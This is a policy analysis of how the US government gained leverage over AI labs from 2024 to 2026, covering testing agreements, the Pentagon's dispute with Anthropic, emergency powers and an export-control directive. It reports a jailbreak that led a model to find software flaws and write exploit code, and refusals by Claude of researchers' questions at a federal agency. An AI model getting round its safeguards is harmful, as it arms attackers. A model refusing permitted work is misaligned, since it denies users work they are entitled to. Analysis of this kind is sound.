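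Existing channels don't provide the deeper vetting that would help against recruited employees. They also don't provide regular staged attacks by intelligence agencies using their own tools, or the government's best techniques for making tamper-resistant hardware. The partnerships in the June memo could cover vetting and staged attacks, and the joint research might produce better hardware. The company could keep the weights under all of these measures, but many of them would bring officials into the lab or give them a say over who works there.

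## What contracts and testing agreements gave the US government, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, federal agencies have signed agreements to test AI labs' models and to buy access to them. Those agreements, and one public dispute over their terms, are the best available record of what officials ask for when they work closely with a lab.

### Testing before release

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, test their major new models before and after release. The institute would give the companies feedback on safety and work with its British counterpart. The agreements gave the institute access and a chance to advise, but no power to delay a release. Testers can usually work through a connection that the company controls, so an agreement like this doesn't require a lab to hand over its weights.

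The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and shifted its focus to national security. The testing has sometimes improved security directly. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

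Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, a month after Anthropic revealed how good Mythos was at hacking. Gold reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the centre can test models before and after launch, and that it had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold that the centre has far less staff and computing power than the companies it tests. NIST said that developers often supply versions with some or all of their safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the model can do. Officials who tested such a version would be using a more dangerous model than any customer gets.

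None of these deals gave the government a veto. They did tell officials which models were worth wanting, months before the public knew.

### The June order and the NSA's request

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second, more secretive review. According to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, the NSA and CISA were to develop classified tests to identify models with advanced hacking abilities. The order invites developers of these "covered frontier models" to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and forbids agencies to turn the arrangement into a compulsory licence.

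The 30 days of access may delay a release by less than 30 days, because a lab can let officials in while its own staff are still testing. If officials get access only once the model is otherwise ready, the release is delayed by a month, which is a long time in an industry where Amodei called six weeks "very substantial".

The order also asks developers to work with the government to choose which partners get early access to a model for protecting critical infrastructure. This gives officials some influence over who may use the model, a mild form of one of the three kinds of control. Companies can decline, at least formally. The ban on licensing still left the government free to use older powers, and it issued an export-control directive ten days later.

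In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency had a key role in the new testing programme, but that the deputy director didn't say which companies had joined. Wanting access doesn't give the NSA a legal right to it, and an agency that tests models for dangerous hacking abilities has a good reason to want to see every one. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and it would learn from the same tests which models could help it do so. The order, as Greenberg Traurig describes it, doesn't separate testing for dangerous abilities from finding models the NSA could use for its own hacking.

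### What the Pentagon bought

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. The contracts were to develop and supply AI tools for military work, and included no promise to protect any company's model weights.

The fullest public account of a relationship between an AI lab and the US government is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling on the first of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a less restricted version for national security customers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top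 Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that policy. After it supplied a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. In practice, the government already had a working copy of Claude, and Anthropic could limit its use only by contract.

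On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks at the end of February. The terms it published allowed "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI would run the model on cloud servers with its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. It said the agreement excluded domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, largely by citing existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism it added an explicit bar on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements for "lawful operational use" with a larger group that included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia.

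| Arrangement | What the government got | What the company could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing deals, 2024 and May 2026 | Access to new models before and after release | Whether and when to release |
| Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic | Use of Claude within the company's policy | The limits on use, and the training of later models |
| Classified-network agreements, 2026 | Lawful use on secret systems, with some added limits in OpenAI's case | The training of later models |
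| Order of 2 June 2026 | Up to 30 days' early access and a voice in who else gets it | Whether to take part |

The Pentagon claimed broader rights to use the labs' models in the third row than in the second because purchasing policy had changed, and nobody had offered the labs better protection in exchange.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

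Amodei thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that surveillance law was out of date because AI makes it possible to learn things about Americans that legislators had never considered, so a promise to obey the law would permit too much surveillance.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who later got the job of writing breach-reporting protocols, exchanged draft clauses with Amodei for three months. His main practical objection was that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time if it needed to cross one of the two lines, which he said the company's leaders had told him in December. Officials took this to mean that a supplier wanted to approve military operations. Anthropic saw its limits as describing what the product could safely do, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch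 suppliers.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

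At 3.47pm on the 27th, before the deadline expired, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do commercial business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

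The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers asked the company what the designation meant for them. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026.

That estimate came from a company trying to win a lawsuit, but even if it is only roughly right, the Pentagon contract was a small part of what Anthropic could lose. Spread evenly over two years, the contract was worth at most $100 million a year, and Anthropic could easily have given it up. A loss of $2 billion would be 20 times as much, and it would come from other customers leaving, because many of them also sell to the military.

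### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two suits because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Congress passed the provision in 2010, when it was worried about foreign tampering with technology. Lin held that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of an adversary. Hegseth had also gone well beyond the statute, which doesn't allow him to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with a company.

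By then the Pentagon's technical case had largely failed. Its only analysis was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this to a model already in use, and eventually dropped that claim. It then argued that a future model might arrive with hidden changes, and that it no longer trusted Anthropic not to make them. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before anyone uses it.

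Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, in violation of the Fifth. She thought officials wanted to make a public example of the company. Control Plane had suggested this motive as a guess earlier in the year, but Lin had the government's own documents as evidence.

The evidence on motive is mixed, though. Hegseth set his deadline two days before Amodei's public refusal, which suggests that the contract mattered to him regardless of what Amodei said in public. But the press had been covering the argument since January, and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. Anthropic had imposed the same limits for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Lin also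 pointed out that a government that feared sabotage would hardly have kept negotiating or later discussed using Mythos.

She didn't order the Pentagon to buy Claude. Both sides agreed that it could choose any supplier it liked.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, gave the best short defence of the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that a supplier the military depends on shouldn't also reserve control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders then can't be sure what the product will do. This is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, but a much weaker one for telling contractors to cut all their ties with Anthropic.

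### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the Pentagon's action was "spectacular overreach", according to *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026).

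On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, in an opinion by Katsas that Rao joined. Most of the case depended on a difference in wording between two statutes. An analysis on Mondaq explains that section 3252 covers what an "adversary" might do, while section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it.

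Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile, given the other words in that list. The majority disagreed. The judges considered Anthropic a risk because it trains restrictions into Claude that could stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considers necessary and contractually permitted. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but the statute depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute.

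The court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two incidents the court relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had supposedly objected that a military operation would break its terms. Both incidents look like weaker evidence in Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The supposed objection was a remark by an unnamed executive to another company, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic didn't object to the operation.

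Katsas was more persuasive about what might happen in an emergency. He described the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Training from months earlier could cause such a failure without the company accessing the deployed model, and testing might not reveal the problem beforehand. But the same is true of any AI model trained to refuse some requests, including those of the Pentagon's other suppliers.

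The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It agreed that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech but, contrary to Lin, found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. It held that the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic replied later and didn't change Hegseth's mind.

Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that justifies blacklisting, in a passage quoted by Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She read section 4713 as requiring malicious intent, as section 3252 does, which would keep the statute aimed at sabotage. Unlike a saboteur, who depends on the buyer not knowing, a supplier that states its limits openly gives the buyer a chance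 to go elsewhere.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's analysis, applied the majority's reading to other suppliers. A logistics company might refuse to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider might threaten to cut off service over unpaid bills. Either could disrupt an operation, and it's hard to see why they wouldn't count as supply-chain risks if Anthropic does.

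On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling gave the petition a better chance than most.

The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The surviving designation is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced in February. It doesn't cover the rest of the government, and, according to Mondaq's analysis, a contractor may still be free to use Claude in unrelated business. By 19 October the Pentagon hadn't posted the formal exclusion order it needs for broad enforcement, according to Steptoe.

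### Procurement or protection

Critics of government partnership can point to an appeals court that accepted a supplier's published limits as a national security risk. The National Law Review observed that a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to American companies whose restrictions obstruct the government. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, noted that the Pentagon could have let the contract run down through ordinary purchasing procedures. The Pentagon instead responded to the lab's refusal by using a power designed to protect government systems from attack, which other labs will have noticed.

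Some of Anthropic's supporters favour more government involvement in AI security. The Foundation for American Innovation, which wants stronger security standards for AI data centres, filed a brief for Anthropic with several others, including Dwarkesh Patel. So did employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity.

But the government pressured Anthropic through purchasing. Hegseth threatened to stop agencies and contractors from buying Claude, or to use the law to force Anthropic to supply it. Lin's account gives no sign that Hegseth threatened to withhold warnings about hackers, end joint testing or cancel anyone's clearance. Anthropic kept its weights and its two limits, and one court ruled that much of the punishment was illegal.

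The dispute is also close to a test of whether a lab keeps getting security help after it refuses an unrelated demand. Anthropic refused a demand that mattered to the White House. Within weeks it was briefing senior officials on Mythos, and by the end of April the NSA was reportedly using the model. According to an official who spoke to the Associated Press, Anthropic and the NSA later tested it together on government systems. This is decent evidence that agencies will not cut off a lab for disobeying.

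It isn't conclusive, because the government badly wanted Mythos and would have lost access to it by ending the relationship. A lab with a less impressive model might have fared worse. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic check whether Claude would reveal secrets about nuclear weapons, also sent the company stop-work orders after Trump's announcement. Lin doesn't specify which work stopped. If it included that testing, then Anthropic lost some security help because of a dispute over military contracts.

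Competition among labs protected Anthropic less than Forethought's argument for it might suggest. Hegseth could punish Anthropic because he had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours. Competition did ensure that the Pentagon's demands couldn't stop Anthropic from selling to everyone else, but it also meant that any one company's refusal limited the government much less.

The majority's reasoning may matter more in the long run than the designation. Once the Pentagon had a copy of Claude that Anthropic could not access or change, contractual limits were a fairly small obstacle, and the judges worried more about how the model had been trained. A customer that can't accept refusals built into a model will eventually want a say in how the company builds the next one. The June memo's limits on changing AI systems that American forces depend on already give the government some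 of that say. Officials would then be using the government's position as a large customer to move from claiming a right to use models to directing their development.

A lab that never sold to the military would avoid arguments over contract terms, but section 4713 would still let the Pentagon keep the lab's products out of its contractors' work. Few large AI companies could avoid having customers who also work for the Pentagon.

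## Emergency powers and export controls without any partnership

A lab that turns down the NSA's help still has to obey federal law, and some of the president's powers over private companies don't depend on a partnership. Cheng and Katzke's forecast of soft nationalisation assumes that officials have many policy tools available. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them, and two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide the same day.

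### Why a president needs a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to seize the mills.

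Judges still use Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion as a guide. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the president acted against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because, five years earlier, Congress had rejected a power to seize factories in labour disputes.

A president who took over an AI lab's data centre citing only an emergency would have the same problem. Truman did have a law for requisitioning property, the Defense Production Act of 1950, but his lawyers told the Court that its procedures were too slow. Congress let that part of the Act expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Military Selective Service Act still gives the president a narrower power to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed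 forces. Nobody has tested whether this power covers a data centre, let alone a model.

*Youngstown* therefore makes it hard for a president to take custody of a model by decree. It constrains officials much less when they use powers Congress has granted, and most of those powers let them give a company orders without taking possession of anything.

### The Defense Production Act

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the surviving parts of the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the strength of the government's case depends on what it demands. The easiest demand to justify is priority. Agencies routinely use the Act to put their orders, including orders for software, ahead of other customers', so the Pentagon could demand earlier access to the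 same Claude that everyone else gets.

The Act also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses. Officials might use this to demand Claude without Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. They would argue that this is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic would argue that it doesn't sell such a product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording arguably favours the government, but the government has rarely used this power since the Korean War and few courts have examined it.

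Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, although the department can direct otherwise. Anthropic could also argue that its training choices are speech, though no court has settled whether they are.

Presidents have delegated most of these powers, so a cabinet secretary can usually sign the order. Wilfully disobeying such an order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expected a company to comply under protest and ask a judge for a restraining order, which it might get within days. The judge could decide whether the demand went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

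Hegseth never issued an order. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the end of the week in favour of the supply-chain designation. A threat can work without an order if the company gives in, but Anthropic didn't give in.

Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill to extend them for five years. Trump invoked the Act again on 22 October to support oil production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The administration evidently thought that at least part of the Act was still in force. But that use involved financial incentives, so it is weak evidence that the power to compel a company had also survived.

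### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury, which usually carries out these orders, already bars Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so it could presumably stop a lab from serving customers in particular countries. The Act lets the president confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only if the property belongs to foreigners involved, so it wouldn't let the president confiscate an American company's weights.

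The Act also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. Two federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. An AI model's answers might qualify too, although no court has settled the point.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, again by six to three, that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits to justify the tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the decision distinguished the president's power under the Act to regulate imports from Congress's constitutional power to tax.

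The ruling does not affect the president's power to block foreign transactions, but it matters for more ambitious uses of the Act. The Act lets the president "direct and compel" the use of property in which a foreigner has an interest, and a president might claim that this allows him to direct the work of a lab with foreign investors. After the tariff case, he would have reason to expect courts to be sceptical of that claim.

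### Secrecy orders and wartime communications

Three older laws could apply to parts of a lab's work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent commissioner can forbid an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application if a defence agency says that publication would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year and the commissioner can renew it. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. An order could suppress a training method that a lab tried to patent, but a lab can avoid this by keeping the method as a trade secret, as labs already do with their most valuable methods.

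Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design a nuclear weapon is automatically secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A lab might therefore break the law by releasing a model that could produce such a design. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Congress would have to pass a new law to extend this kind of secrecy to AI methods in general.

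The Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to allowing a seizure. Once the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, he can close facilities for wire communication or let a federal department use or control them, if the government pays the owners. The Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services "incidental" to sending messages by wire. A government lawyer might argue that this covers a data centre that answers prompts over the internet, but that would considerably stretch a law about telephones and telegraphs.

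President Wilson took over the telephone and telegraph companies in 1918 under an earlier wartime law, and the Supreme Court refused to review his judgment that the takeover was necessary. If a president took over an AI lab, a court might likewise review whether the lab's building counted as a communications facility, but not whether the takeover was necessary.

| Power | What it allows over a model | Who signs | What a court can review |
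|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders, and perhaps a forced sale without the lab's limits on use | The president or a secretary acting for him | Whether the order fits the statute and the Constitution |
| Emergency economic powers | A block on dealings with foreigners | The president declares the emergency and the Treasury usually acts on it | Whether the action fits the statute, but seldom whether the emergency is real |
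| Export controls | A licence requirement for exports and some foreign access | The Commerce Department | Whether Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not whether its decision was reasonable |
| Invention secrecy orders | Secrecy for methods in patent applications | The patent commissioner, at a defence agency's request | Mainly the inventor's claim for compensation |
| Atomic-energy secrecy | A ban on revealing nuclear weapons designs, perhaps including through a model | Nobody, because the secrecy is automatic | Whether the information is covered, once the government sues or prosecutes |
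| Wartime communications powers | Closure or control of communications facilities, perhaps including data centres | The president, after proclaiming war or a threat of war | Whether the law covers the facility, and the owner's compensation |

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

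At 5.21pm that Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

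Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department sends such letters privately and fairly regularly, usually to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but calls a ban on every foreign national in the world unprecedented. The National Law Review (2026) describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

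The two sides gave different reasons for the directive. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, had found that certain prompts made Fable identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic called the technique narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

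David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, thought the jailbreak was much more serious, saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only when Anthropic refused. Emil Michael of the Pentagon later said that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

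Other officials said the trouble had begun weeks earlier, over who had access to Mythos. In a Washington Post story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, two anonymous White House officials said they had approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that about 50 more already had the model. They said Anthropic took days to name them, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off that company's access. The Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA wanted export controls at that point, but others in the administration thought that was too drastic.

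A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this, telling the Post that the company hadn't withheld any partner's name and that officials first threatened export controls on 12 June. One of the officials also accused Anthropic of not complying with the voluntary testing scheme in the executive order of 2 June. This is the weakest of the stated reasons, because the order gave officials 60 days to develop part of the scheme and only ten had passed. Anthropic says the US government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

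The accounts are partly compatible, because officials who already distrusted Anthropic could easily have taken Amazon's report more seriously than it deserved. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on the Thursday, and that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claims, the directive is hard to explain without the earlier quarrel over Mythos.

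### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and federal agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Fable stayed offline. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable the next day.

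By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This suggests officials had less reason to ban the original version than they claimed, though the testers' report isn't public.

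Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's undertakings in a letter quoted by The Indian Express (2026). The company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

- earlier access for officials to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic's staff helping to test them;
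- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and advance copies of its threat intelligence reports;
- dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for joint research;
- work with the government and other labs on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The directive didn't produce all of this, because some of it continued cooperation that was already nearly two years old. But Lutnick's list covers future models unrelated to Amazon's report. A ban that lasted less than three weeks helped give officials a continuing role in Anthropic's releases, and Anthropic got no promise of protection from foreign spies in return.

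The episode is an imperfect test of what happens to a lab without a partnership, because Anthropic had been cooperating with federal testers. Officials knew about the extra Mythos customers because the company had shared its list with them. A more secretive lab might have avoided that quarrel, but it would still have been exposed to the export-control law and to Amazon's report.

### The weak point in the government's case

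The legal difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never receive its model. They send questions over the internet and get answers, while the weights stay on servers they can't inspect.

Under U.S. export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, even inside the United States, counts as a "deemed export" to the employee's country. A ban on showing foreign employees the weights would fit this rule fairly well. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, but warns that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

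Commerce went much further by covering anyone who used the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt probably isn't a "release" of technology. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The rules for deemed exports also exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Officials might reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, but like reconstructing source code, this is a laborious way to extract something the customer never received.

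Commerce's citations didn't help its case. One was a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries that includes Russia and China, yet the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. A Biden-era rule that put certain model weights on the control list might have given the department a clearer basis, but the Trump administration had abandoned it in May 2025.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law hadn't traditionally covered such use. The bill makes it harder for the government to argue that Congress had already given it the power, but it doesn't put the president in Truman's position, since a bill passed by one chamber isn't a refusal by Congress.

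Even a good legal argument may not get a lab's product back quickly. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law that normally lets judges strike down unreasonable agency actions. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would struggle to win by showing that the jailbreak was trivial. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the directive on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

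### The request to limit GPT-5.6

The White House got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. It asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners the government had approved, according to Gold in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI complied, but said it didn't believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". The Indian Express reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked the idea of the government picking customers.

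The limited release began on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. OpenAI could see what might happen to a lab that refused, which makes it difficult to call the request voluntary. But OpenAI also agreed that such models need extensive safety testing, so fear of a directive may not have been its only reason for complying.

Asked in October whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Michael said they were and mentioned the Justice Department's enforcement powers as another tool, according to Stan. Michael was by then a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, responsible for relations with the labs. A lab that gets a polite request from him therefore has good reason to consider what he might do if it refuses.

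### How much control a partnership adds

Suppose, with invented figures, that officials would take control of a lab's model in 80% of serious crises if the lab had a security partnership with them, and in 60% if it didn't. The partnership would then add 20 percentage points, and attributing the full 80 to it would overstate its effect by a factor of four.

The June directive suggests that the second figure could be high, at least for control over releases. The difference between the two figures could also be smaller than 20 points. If the officials who spoke to the Post are right, they acted largely because they no longer trusted Anthropic. A close partner might keep their trust and never receive such a directive, so a partnership could even reduce the risk.

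But the calculation leaves out how quickly officials get control. Suppose a crisis lasts 90 days, and officials with a partnership need one day to start using the model for their own purposes, while officials without one need 60 days to issue orders, answer lawsuits and set up the machines. The expected time under government control is then 0.8 × 89, or about 71 days, with a partnership and 0.6 × 30, or 18 days, without one. The partnership raises the probability of control by a third but roughly quadruples its expected duration. The difference in speed matters much less for a veto, since the directive took effect within hours.

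Secrecy also affects how soon officials face opposition. Anthropic told the public about the directive on the day it arrived, the press published the letter four days later, and a customer had sued within two weeks. Security experts wrote an open letter against the ban. Officials who secretly redirected a model on a classified site would face no such publicity or opposition for months or years.

The calculation also holds only if officials can run whatever they seize. Truman's government relied on the steel companies' own managers, and a lab's staff would be harder to replace. Someone has to load the weights onto thousands of chips, keep the system working and judge whether its answers are reliable. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders first, but that power excludes employment contracts, so the government couldn't use it to stop engineers from resigning. After a few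 years of partnership, officials and contractors might know how to run the model without the lab's engineers.

### What officials can get without a partnership

Officials already have something close to a veto over release. Their legal authority is doubtful, but a lab can lose weeks of business before a judge considers it, and that is usually enough to make the lab negotiate. But export controls apply to foreigners, so a lab that could verify its customers' citizenship and do without its foreign staff might keep selling to Americans. Anthropic shut Fable down within the United States because it couldn't tell which users were American.

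Existing law gives the government a weaker claim to use a lab's models. It can probably demand that a lab serve it first, and it has a reasonable argument for removing contractual limits, but it has no tested power to take an American lab's weights in peacetime. Officials would probably need a copy in their possession to use a model for long against its owner's wishes. The Pentagon had already bought a copy of Claude when it quarrelled with Anthropic.

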